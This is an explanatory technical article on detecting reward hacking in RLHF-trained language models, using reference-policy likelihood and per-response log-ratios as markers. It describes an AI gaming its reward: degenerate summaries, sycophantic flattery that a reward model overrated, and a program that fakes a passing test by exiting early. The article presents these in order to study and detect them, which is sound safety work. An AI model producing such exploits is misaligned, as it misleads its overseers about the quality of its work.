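# Low reference-policy likelihood as a per-sample marker of reward hacking

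## Background: reward models, reference policies and reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for a measure scores well on it but does badly at the goal behind it. In language model training, the measure is often a reward model, a neural network that scores responses in place of a human judge. Reward models make mistakes, so when developers optimise a language model against one, some high-scoring responses are real improvements and others score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. People can often tell which is which by reading the responses, but human review is slow and expensive.

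An easier sign to obtain would be the probability that the language model gave each response before optimisation began. A tiny probability means that the original model would almost never have produced the response, and the reward model probably never saw anything like it in training. How useful this sign is depends on how developers build and optimise these models.

### From pretrained model to optimised policy

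Most of the relevant research uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) described an early version in detail. They trained models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" started from a model pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train this model further on posts paired with the posters' own summaries. Next, hired labelers read a post with two candidate summaries and picked the better one. The published dataset holds 64,832 of these comparisons. The judgements were noisy, with labelers agreeing with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreeing with one another 73% of the time.

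The reward model learns from these pairs. It is a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new output layer that returns a single number, r(x, y), for a post x and a summary y. Training minimises the average of

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where y₁ is the summary the labeler preferred, y₂ is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred summary scores well above its rival. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary.

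The last step is optimisation, by either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the fine-tuned model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the weights.

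The policy, π, is the model being optimised, and π(y|x) is the probability it gives to response y after prompt x. With best-of-n, the policy is the whole procedure of drawing n responses and selecting one. The reference policy, π_ref, is the frozen model from which optimisation starts, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning.

Training recipes have grown more complex since 2020. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, some of which replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for example in mathematics. The reference policy can then be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning, in which case "before optimisation" means only before the latest round.

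### Proxy reward and gold reward

The proxy reward is the score that the optimiser raises, and it can come from a reward model or a program. The gold reward is the quality that the proxy stands for. In practice it is measured by human judges or, in many experiments, by a stronger model used in their place. An exploit is a response whose proxy reward is high because of an error in the proxy. A genuine improvement also has a high proxy reward, but its gold reward is higher too.

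Formal work on reward hacking mostly deals with whole policies. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. They proved that, across all stochastic policies, a pair is unhackable only if both functions rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. Nearly every proxy is therefore hackable by some change of policy, so the important question is which changes those are.

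*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. A proxy is a reward function that correlates with the true reward under the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive more or less as people do, but the correlation can break once optimisation raises average speed in other ways.

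These definitions concern averages, but a per-sample marker has to classify each response individually. A policy that hacks its reward may still write many good responses, and one that has improved overall may write a few exploits.

### The KL penalty

Developers who use RLHF usually try to keep the policy near its starting point. The standard objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

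Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response drawn from π, and r(x, y) is the proxy reward. E stands for the average over prompts and responses. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and β sets the price of moving. A large β holds the policy close, while a small one leaves it free to chase reward. The divergence is itself an average over the policy's own responses:

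KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ]

The quantity inside the brackets is the log-ratio of one response. If the reference policy gives a response a probability of one in a million and the optimised policy gives it one in a hundred, the log-ratio is the natural logarithm of 10,000, or about 9.2 nats. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty is large when the optimised policy puts substantial probability where the reference policy put little. He describes this penalty as the most popular way of restraining RLHF as of 2026.

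Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep it from producing text too different from what the reward model saw in training. The marker applies the second idea to individual responses rather than to training as a whole. It uses either the reference log-likelihood, log π_ref(y|x), or the full log-ratio of each finished response, and these two measures can rank responses differently.

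Best-of-n sampling has no explicit KL penalty, but its KL divergence from the reference policy depends only on n and equals log n − (n−1)/n. Even at n = 1,000, this is only about 5.9 nats.

### Overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the classic measurement of how far a model can be optimised against a proxy reward before further optimisation stops helping. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

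The proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose with it at first, then peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold reward under best-of-n follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

with the reference policy's average set to zero. (This β is a fitted constant and has nothing to do with the price in the KL penalty.) The curve peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance all the gain has gone, and beyond it the optimised policy is worse than the one it started from. Having chosen the formula on data up to n = 1,000, the team tested it at n up to 60,000, and it predicted well. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimisation.

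Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d), and used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. A policy can drift in ways that change neither the proxy nor the gold reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. Both observations make it harder to infer hacking directly from the distance from the reference policy. In their runs, the explicit KL penalty improved the gold reward no more than early stopping would have, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

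Later work has mostly refined these GPT-3-era results. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the achievable gain in gold reward grows like the square root of the smaller of the KL budget and log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Ten times as many comparisons therefore add only about 2.3 nats to the KL budget that the proxy can support.

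Stiennon and colleagues had found the same rise and fall with human judges. They trained a series of policies to optimise an early version of their reward model with increasing strength, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but under heavier optimisation the labelers' judgments diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became negatively correlated with them.

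"Learning to summarize from human feedback" includes samples from one of its most heavily optimised policies. One Reddit post was by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary opens "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and continues with complaints about the damage to his fitness and swearing about his "policy". Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a dishonest roommate use the same stock phrases, including the misspellings, and end with pleas for help ("pls halp"). Each summary still conveys the rough gist of its post. This policy had a KL divergence of about 250 from the supervised model. If that figure is in nats, the policy gave its own summaries, on a geometric average, more than 10¹⁰⁰ times the probability that the supervised model gave them. Any sensible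 threshold on reference likelihood would catch text like this.

Some exploits are harder to detect, such as flattery written in ordinary, fluent English. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model validate nearly anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert uses the episode to illustrate over-optimisation and notes that the training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics.

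### The suspicion and the difficulty

A reward model is trained largely on comparisons between responses that the reference policy wrote, or others much like them, so its scores have little support for other kinds of response. A high score for a response that the reference policy would almost never write is therefore suspect, which is the reason to treat low likelihood as a marker of reward hacking. The definition in *Correlated Proxies* requires the proxy to track the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, but allows the two to differ by any amount on behaviour that the base policy rarely or never produces. The definition does not show that they do differ there, so the argument must also explain why reward models go wrong on unlikely text.

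Low reference-policy likelihood can also mark a good answer, because optimisation is meant to produce answers the reference policy rarely gives. If a weak model solves a hard problem once in ten thousand attempts, a correct solution is a very unlikely response for that model. The better an answer is relative to what the reference policy can manage, the more it may look like an exploit. The summarisation data provide slight evidence of this. On pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers preferred the summary with the higher probability under that model 54% of the time. On pairs from the version trained with human feedback, the figure was 47%, again using the supervised model's probabilities. Length confounds the comparison, since longer summaries tend to have lower probability and labelers tended to like them, but high reference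 likelihood was no longer a sign of quality for the summaries from the model trained with human feedback.

### Judging a flag

The marker can be tested empirically on a set of responses that all have high proxy reward. The gold reward divides these responses into exploits and genuine improvements. The marker gives each response a suspicion score, such as its negative reference log-likelihood, and flags every response above some threshold. The hit rate is the share of exploits that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of genuine improvements that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

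To avoid choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots hit rate against false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a random exploit gets a higher suspicion score than a random genuine improvement, with ties counting one half. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) gives this interpretation for detectors in general. For example, if two exploits score 90 and 70 and two improvements score 80 and 40, the marker orders three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. This marker's AUROC could also fall below 50%, which would mean that the improvements were typically less likely under the reference policy than the exploits.

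*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives the standard result that no score can achieve a better hit rate than the likelihood ratio at any false-positive rate, in the context of the related task of detecting inputs from outside the training distribution. For exploits, that ratio would be the probability of a response among exploits divided by its probability among genuine improvements. Both probabilities are unknown, so reference likelihood is a substitute, and it works only to the extent that it ranks responses in a similar order to the ratio.

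A marker of reward hacking has to separate exploits from improvements, so it should be tested with improvements as the comparison group. A marker may separate garbled summaries from the reference policy's typical output very well and still fail that test.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how common exploits are. If 50 of 1,000 high-scoring responses are exploits, a marker with a hit rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% flags 40 exploits and 95 good responses.

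## How the score is computed

Scoring a finished response takes one pass through the reference policy and no new text generation. At every position in a text, a language model outputs a probability for each token that could come next. A program generates text by sampling from those probabilities. To score a response, it instead feeds in the prompt followed by the response and looks up the probability of each response token given everything before it. Lambert does this in a few lines of code that run the sequence through the model, convert the outputs to log-probabilities, select the entries for the tokens that occur, and add them up.

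For a response y of T tokens, the summed reference log-likelihood is

log π_ref(y|x) = Σₜ log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

with t running from 1 to T. The last token is the one that ends the text, since a response that stops has a different probability from one that carries on. The prompt's own tokens stay out of the sum. Dividing by T gives the per-token reference log-likelihood, (1/T) log π_ref(y|x). Many papers report this as perplexity, which is the exponential of its negative.

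The log-ratio needs a second pass, through the optimised policy. It splits into token terms in the same way:

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = Σₜ [ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

Reference log-likelihood measures how probable the text was before optimisation, while the log-ratio measures how much more probable optimisation has made it. People sometimes call both quantities "the KL".

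Part of the confusion comes from best-of-n sampling. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) wanted a KL penalty for a single chosen response, so they treated the choice as a policy that always produces that response. The response's log-probability under that policy is log 1 = 0, so the log-ratio reduces to −log π_ref(y|x), the reference log-likelihood with its sign changed. Actual best-of-n sampling can select a response only if it is among the n draws, so the response's probability is at most n times its reference probability. Its true log-ratio therefore cannot exceed log n, or about 4.9 nats for n = 128.

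### A worked example

Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle. One candidate answer is an ordinary 200-token explanation. The other is ten tokens of praise for the user's taste in kettles, which the reward model scores highly. For simplicity, assume every token within an answer has the same probability.

| | Long explanation | Short praise |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 200 | 10 |
| Reference probability per token | 0.60 | 0.01 |
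| Optimised policy's probability per token | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Summed reference log-likelihood | −102.2 | −46.1 |
| Per-token reference log-likelihood | −0.51 | −4.61 |
| Log-ratio | 6.6 | 39.1 |

The summed likelihood makes the explanation look worse, only because it is long. The per-token likelihood and the log-ratio both pick out the praise.

These two measures can also disagree. Suppose a user asks for ten random two-digit numbers, each of which is one token. A model that does this properly gives each number a probability of about 0.01, so the answer has the same reference log-likelihood as the praise, summed or averaged. If optimisation has not changed how the model picks numbers, the log-ratio is zero. A marker based on reference likelihood would therefore flag a good answer that one based on the log-ratio would not.

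### Negative values and KL estimators

A log-ratio is negative whenever the optimised policy gives a response less probability than the reference policy did. Some responses must lose probability if others gain it, because each policy's probabilities add up to one. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5 while the optimised policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The log-ratios are 0.59 and −1.61. The KL divergence is their average weighted by the optimised policy's probabilities, which is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37. Responses with negative log-ratios have become less likely, and they never have enough weight to make the full average negative. An average over a small sample can still be negative, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*.

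Large negative values should be rare. If the responses are drawn from the optimised policy, the share with a log-ratio below −c is at most e⁻ᶜ, so fewer than 1% can fall below −5. When many do, the likely cause is a mismatch between the settings used to generate the text and those used to score it. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for its reinforcement learning library describes two such cases. Top-k sampling picks only from the k most likely tokens, and may keep picking tokens that the optimised policy now rates lower than the reference policy does. A minimum length has a similar effect, because the program keeps generating text when the model would otherwise stop. The FAQ warns that a negative KL turns the training penalty into a bonus, which may be easier for the model to exploit than the reward itself.

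Many training libraries record a different quantity that cannot be negative. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three ways to estimate the divergence from samples. With r standing for π_ref divided by π, they are

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

The plain log-ratio is k1. Averaged over the policy's samples, k1 and k3 give the correct KL divergence, while k2 is slightly off when the policies are close and further off when they are not. Schulman tested all three on two normal distributions with a true divergence of 0.005. The standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) describes k1 and k3 as the usual choices for language models, with libraries computing them for each token and summing the results. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm,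 uses k3, so the "KL" in a training log for a response may be a sum of k3 terms.

Such a sum is a poor substitute for the log-ratio of an individual response. Suppose optimisation has made one token about 20 times as likely, a log-ratio of 3, and another about one-twentieth as likely, a log-ratio of −3. Under k2 both score 4.5. Under k3 the first scores 2.0 and the second scores 16.1. A marker of reward hacking is meant to find text that optimisation has made more likely, but k3 gives more weight to text that it has made less likely. A single sampled token that has become much less likely can dominate the total for a whole response.

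The non-negative estimators do help in one way, by shrinking small shifts. In the kettle example, the k3 total is 0.1 for the explanation and 29.3 for the praise, so the slight drift that gave the long explanation a log-ratio of 6.6 almost disappears.

Later work found limits to the claim in Schulman's post that k3 appears to be strictly better than k2. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that k3 can have severe bias or infinite variance when the tails of the two distributions differ a lot. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* also reports unbounded variance for k3. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) applied the estimators to whole responses from diffusion language models and found that the exponential in k3 magnified instability during training, while k2 stayed stable. According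 to PyTorch's documentation, k3 estimates the KL divergence only on tokens sampled from the policy being scored. On other text, it is still non-negative but no longer estimates KL.

Amini and colleagues propose an estimator that computes the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, over the whole vocabulary, and adds these values up along the response. The result is never negative, and its variance is no higher than that of the plain log-ratio. As a per-response marker, however, it measures how much the models' next-token distributions differ, regardless of which token was chosen. If both models give the chosen token the same probability but assign different probabilities to the alternatives, the position still adds to the total.

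Most of this work is about reducing noise in the estimate of an average. Noise reduction is less necessary for a per-sample marker, because the log-ratio of one finished response can be computed exactly and keeps its sign.

### Length

Every token adds a negative or zero term to the summed log-likelihood, so longer responses tend to have lower totals whatever they contain. Averaging over tokens removes this accumulation, but the score still depends on length. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured the trend for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B on translation, summarisation and school mathematics, using 2,000 examples from each dataset. The model looked less confident in longer outputs by the summed score, but more confident in them by perplexity, which is based on the per-token average. A marker that uses this average may therefore flag too many short answers.

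The researchers correct for length by fitting a straight line that predicts the score from the length, then keeping only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. For translation, where quality hardly depended on length, they only subtracted the trend. In summarisation, longer outputs were slightly better, and in mathematics they were less accurate, so the researchers used graded outputs to estimate how quality changed with length and added that effect back. Someone looking for reward hacking without new labels can't take this extra step. If the policy has learned to pad its answers because long ones earn higher rewards, subtracting the length trend may also remove some of the evidence of reward hacking.

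For short answers, normalising by length may make little difference. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends raw probabilities for short answers and length-normalised ones for long answers, where raw values become tiny. On short-answer questions about images, switching between the two changed the AUROC of its uncertainty score by at most 0.01. The paper also notes that a length-normalised probability is no longer the model's probability of sampling the response, so results that rely on that interpretation no longer apply.

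Averaging has a more serious drawback when only a few tokens matter. A 500-token program might pass its tests because one line makes it exit with a success code before the tests run. Suppose 497 of its tokens have a reference log-probability of −0.5, and the three that carry out the trick each have a reference probability of 0.0001. Those three tokens lower the average only from −0.50 to −0.55, which would be easy to miss among ordinary programs. Looking for the least likely token, or the least likely short stretch, would find the line. But long texts also contain unusual names and numbers, and a longer response is more likely to include a very unlikely token, so the threshold would still have to depend on length.

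Repetition also distorts the average. Each token's probability depends on the text before it, and language models assign higher probability to a phrase once it has started recurring. If a response repeats an odd phrase fifty times, it is mainly the first few copies that lower the average. The later copies can be very likely, which raises it.

### Open-ended prompts

Some prompts have so many natural answers that every particular answer is unlikely. Jinnai and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for famous actors who began their careers on Broadway. They drew 128 responses and computed −log π_ref(y|x) for each. The values ranged from 627 to 5,870, with a mean of 1,854 and a standard deviation of 1,039.

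All 128 responses came from the reference policy, so optimisation explains none of this spread. The standard deviation is well over a hundred times the largest log-ratio that best-of-128 could produce. A raw threshold on summed likelihood would mostly separate these responses by length and other incidental features.

One correction is to subtract the mean score of other responses that the reference policy wrote for the same prompt, then divide by their standard deviation. This allows for prompts on which every answer is unlikely. The result needs careful interpretation because the scores may not follow a bell curve. In the Broadway example, the least likely response was an ordinary sample, yet it lies 3.9 standard deviations from the mean, which would be rare on a bell curve. The most likely response is only 1.2 standard deviations away on the other side. Ranking the response among the samples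 avoids assuming a bell curve, but 128 samples are too few to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand response from a one-in-a-million one. Generating the extra samples also takes computation, and using only one or two per prompt gives a noisy baseline. Differences in length still affect the score unless the comparison responses are about as long as the one being tested.

### Typicality

Another correction uses the reference policy's entropy and needs no extra samples. At each position in the response, the reference policy assigns a probability to every possible next token. The entropy is the average −log p of a token sampled from those probabilities. Comparing the response's actual −log p values with these entropies shows whether its tokens were about as unlikely as ones the policy would have sampled at the same positions.

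Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) give the mathematical basis in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*. They proved that, for long texts sampled from a language model, the average of −log p over the tokens converges to the average entropy along the text. Writing Hₜ for the entropy at position t and vₜ for the variance of −log p there, the size of the gap in standard deviations is

z = [ −(1/T) log π_ref(y|x) − (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ ] / [ (1/T) √(Σₜ vₜ) ]

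A large positive z means that the text is less likely than the model's own samples usually are. The ten random numbers don't count as unusual, because their average −log p and the entropy of an even choice among 100 numbers are both 4.61, which makes the gap zero. Mudireddy and colleagues argue informally that the model's own text should stray by more than α standard deviations at most 1/α² of the time. This bound is loose, since at three standard deviations it allows false alarms on up to 11% of ordinary samples.

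Text can also be suspiciously likely. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about ten tails. All heads comes up less than once in 30,000 tries, and its z is about −3.3. A response that repeats a stock phrase over and over may be odd in the same way, and a marker that flags only low likelihood would miss it.

This happens with real models, at least for images. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) discusses a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. The model gave higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs it was trained on, although it never generated any house numbers. For a model of clothing images, an all-black picture had the highest likelihood of any input tested. The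 paper's test flags inputs whose likelihood is too far from the model's entropy in either direction, and it caught several cases that a simple likelihood threshold would miss. The results varied drastically between types of model, even on the same pair of datasets.

A typicality test can miss text from another source, because that text can have the right average likelihood by coincidence. Nalisnick and colleagues show that their test fails when the other source's typical outputs all lie within the model's own typical set. Higher entropy makes that set larger, so the test is weakest on open-ended prompts, where a correction is most needed. Computing entropy along the response itself can also make nonsense look normal, because the reference policy's next-token distribution may spread out as the response drifts into nonsense, which raises the entropy. And because z is based on an average over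 tokens, it can still miss a few decisive ones.

### Sampling settings

Developers rarely sample from a model's raw probabilities. They may lower the temperature, which makes likely tokens more likely. They may also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Either setting changes the distribution that produces the text, so the definition of a score has to include which distribution it uses.

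Sampling settings can change the score a lot. If a model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, halving the temperature changes them to 0.94 and 0.06. An answer made of 200 such choices, with the likelier token chosen each time, has a log-likelihood of −44.6 at the original temperature and −12.1 at the lower one. Top-p can make the score useless, because a single token outside the permitted set has probability zero, which makes the log-likelihood of the whole answer minus infinity.

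The simplest convention is to score every response at temperature 1 with no tokens removed, and to use the same settings for both policies when computing a log-ratio. Hugging Face also recommends generating text with these settings, so that the samples match the scores. Deployed systems often use other settings, and text sampled at a low temperature will usually look more likely than the raw entropy predicts. A typicality test could flag it for that reason alone. Comparing the text with reference samples drawn at the same settings avoids this false alarm.

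### Wording

The score applies to an exact string of tokens, while a reward model is supposed to judge what the response means and how well it does its job. Jinnai and colleagues give the example of "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it.", which mean the same thing but may get quite different likelihood scores. When an idea can be put in many ways, its probability is split among them, so each wording can be unlikely even if the idea is common. Neither averaging nor a typicality test sums the probability over those wordings.

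The log-ratio removes some of this variation, because a preference for "I'll" cancels out if both policies share it to the same degree. But minor changes from optimisation, such as a learned preference for contractions, still affect the log-ratio, along with any changes that matter more.

To see how well likelihood tracks meaning, Jinnai and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They converted the responses into embeddings, lists of numbers meant to place similar texts close together, and measured how far each was from the centre of its group. The correlation between this distance and log-probability averaged less than 0.1, while the correlation between distance and a response's average similarity to the other samples was between −0.56 and −0.85. The comparison favours similarity, because similarity and distance were computed from the same embeddings. Still, the near-zero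 correlation for log-probability means that an unlikely response was often ordinary in content. Adding a penalty for low likelihood when choosing among responses barely improved on plain best-of-n.

Average similarity isn't affected by harmless rewording, but it may also miss a small change that matters, such as a missing "not" or a line that makes a program skip its tests.

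## Why reward models can be wrong about unlikely responses

A reward model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about rare responses, because those responses contribute little to the average.

Fix one prompt, and let e(y) be the proxy reward of response y minus its gold reward, with both on the same scale. Suppose the mean squared error on samples from the reference policy is ε². Now take any set A of responses to which the reference policy gives a total probability of p. This set contributes p times its own mean squared error to the overall figure, and the remaining responses contribute zero or more, so

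p · E[ e(y)² | y in A ] ≤ ε²

The mean squared error within A is therefore at most ε²/p.

Suppose an excellent reward model has a root-mean-square error ε of 0.1 over reference samples, on a scale where their proxy rewards have a standard deviation of 1. On a set of responses with a total reference probability of 1 in 10,000, its mean squared error could be as high as 0.01 / 0.0001 = 100, which is a root-mean-square error of 10. The model could overrate every response in the set by ten standard deviations, score everything else perfectly, and still have an ε of 0.1. Ordinary testing would probably not reveal the problem, because a test set of 1,000 pairs of reference samples has only an 18% chance of including any of these responses.

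Squared error may not be the best way to judge a reward model that learned from comparisons. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) shows that multiplying every score by a constant changes the squared error but not which response best-of-n selects. Sriraman and Block instead measure how often the proxy and gold rewards disagree about which of two reference samples is better. A low overall disagreement rate also allows large errors on unlikely responses. If a reference sample falls in A with probability p, then a share 2p(1−p) of all pairs have exactly one member in A. With an overall disagreement rate of 5%, the reward model could get every such comparison wrong for any A with a probability of up to about 2.5%.

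### From a set of responses to a whole policy

A policy spreads its probability over many responses, some of them more likely than before and some less. To bound its average error, give each reference sample a weight w(y) = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), which is the exponential of the log-ratio. The average of any quantity over the policy's responses equals the average of w times that quantity over reference samples. This step is known as a change of measure, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use it to find the worst true reward that is consistent with a given proxy. Combined with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it gives

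E_π[ |e(y)| ] ≤ ε · √(1 + χ²)

Here E_π is an average over the policy's responses, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_ref[ (w(y) − 1)² ] = E_π[ w(y) ] − 1

with E_ref an average over reference samples. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. Like KL divergence, it can be written as an average over the policy's own responses, but it averages the probability ratio itself while KL divergence averages the logarithm. A response with a log-ratio of 10 therefore counts as 10 towards the KL divergence and as about 22,000 towards χ².

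The result for sets is a special case. If a policy samples only from A, in the same proportions as the reference policy, every response it samples has a weight of 1/p. With p = 1/10,000, the bound is 0.1 × √10,000 = 10, as before.

For best-of-n sampling without ties, 1 + χ² equals n²/(2n−1), or roughly n/2. The bound on the policy's average error therefore grows like √n, while the KL divergence grows only like log n. At n = 1,000, the average error can be up to about 22 times ε with a KL divergence of 5.9 nats. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that errors on this scale are mathematically possible by constructing a case in which best-of-n falls short of a better policy by at least about 0.17 ε√n.

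Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, derive a sharper version for robots that choose movements with a learned reward model. They show that the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy differs from its gain in true reward by at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the reward model's error among reference samples. An error shared by all responses doesn't affect the bound, since it doesn't change which responses the optimiser selects. The bound holds with equality when the reward model overrates each response in proportion to w − 1. Real reward models need not make errors in this pattern, but in that worst case the log-ratio would be a perfect marker, because ranking responses by log-ratio would also rank them by how much the reward model overrates them.

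A related idea is coverage, which is how much probability the reference policy gives to the kinds of response that another policy produces. Sriraman and Block measure it by the share of the other policy's responses with w(y) ≥ M, for some chosen M, so a high share means poor coverage. A log-ratio marker with a threshold of log M would flag the same responses. For best-of-n, the share is zero for any M above n. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) bounds how far a trained policy can fall short of a comparison policy, and the bound weakens as the reference policy covers the comparison policy less well. Some algorithms for selecting among responses build on bounds of this kind.

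### What the bound leaves open

These bounds allow large errors on unlikely responses but do not imply that such errors occur, since the bounds would be the same for a reward model that scored every unlikely response correctly. Because neural networks can generalise, a reward model that has learned to check arithmetic may correctly score a solution that the reference policy would almost never find.

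The bound doesn't determine the direction of the errors either. A reward model might overrate half the responses in A by 10 and underrate the other half by 10. The marker is meant for responses with high proxy reward, and selecting those would leave mostly the overrated half. Low probability therefore only allows large errors, and we expect overrating because an optimiser has selected for high scores.

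A bigger problem is that the bound concerns the probability of a set, while the marker uses the probability of a single response. Every long response has a tiny probability. The ordinary 200-token explanation of how to descale a kettle had a summed reference log-likelihood of −102.2. If that one response is the set A and ε = 0.1, the bound permits an error of about 10²¹. The calculation is valid but useless, because the limit is similarly large for nearly everything the reference policy writes.

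Reward models respond to features that many responses share, so they make similar errors on similar responses, and the relevant probability is that of a kind of response. Clear explanations of descaling may have a total probability of 0.9 under the reference policy, even though each one is extremely unlikely, while the total for responses that praise the user's taste in kettles might be one in a million. To apply the bound to a single response, someone has to decide which other responses share the features that affect the reward model's score, and this can't be determined from the response's own log-likelihood.

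The log-ratio is only a partial solution. Suppose optimisation has left the model answering the request for ten random two-digit numbers with the same list every time. That list was one of about 10²⁰ equally likely ones, so its log-ratio is about 46 nats and the bound on the reward model's error is very large. But if the reward model treats all such lists alike, its error on this one is the same as on any other. When the error depends only on the kind of response, χ² can be computed over kinds instead of strings. This never increases χ², and in this case it reduces it to zero.

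Bakshi and Bose analyse a simple reward model that adds up weighted features. Its error depends on the ratio of how much the candidates vary in those features to how much the labelled examples do, and the number of labels needed to guarantee an improvement grows in proportion to that ratio. An improbable string with ordinary features, of the kind Jinnai and colleagues often found, therefore poses no special risk for such a model.

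Large errors occur in practice, at least in robotics. In one of Bakshi and Bose's experiments, a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing which was better, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs where they expressed a preference. A policy copied from demonstrations opened the drawer in all 10 runs. A planner then started from this policy and searched hard for movements that scored highly under a reward model trained on the researcher's labels. It failed in all 20 runs. The high accuracy on the labelled data did not carry over to the plans that the search selected.

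### Quantilizers

An early use of this reasoning about probability ratios is the quantilizer, a type of agent proposed by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10%.

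A q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If actions can do harm that the utility function leaves out, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it was under the base distribution, which is 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. Suppose people trading stocks would take an action that crashes the market once in a million decisions. A 0.01-quantilizer would take it at most once in 10,000, however much money the crash would make. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way.

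For a language model, a quantilizer limits the log-ratio of every response to log(1/q), which is 2.3 nats for q = 0.1 and 4.6 nats for q = 0.01, while the KL penalty limits only the average log-ratio. But a quantilizer doesn't identify which actions are harmful. It keeps harmful actions rare if they were rare under the base distribution, but those that were common can become more common. MIRI notes that the method depends strongly on the choice of base distribution and performs poorly in repeated games.

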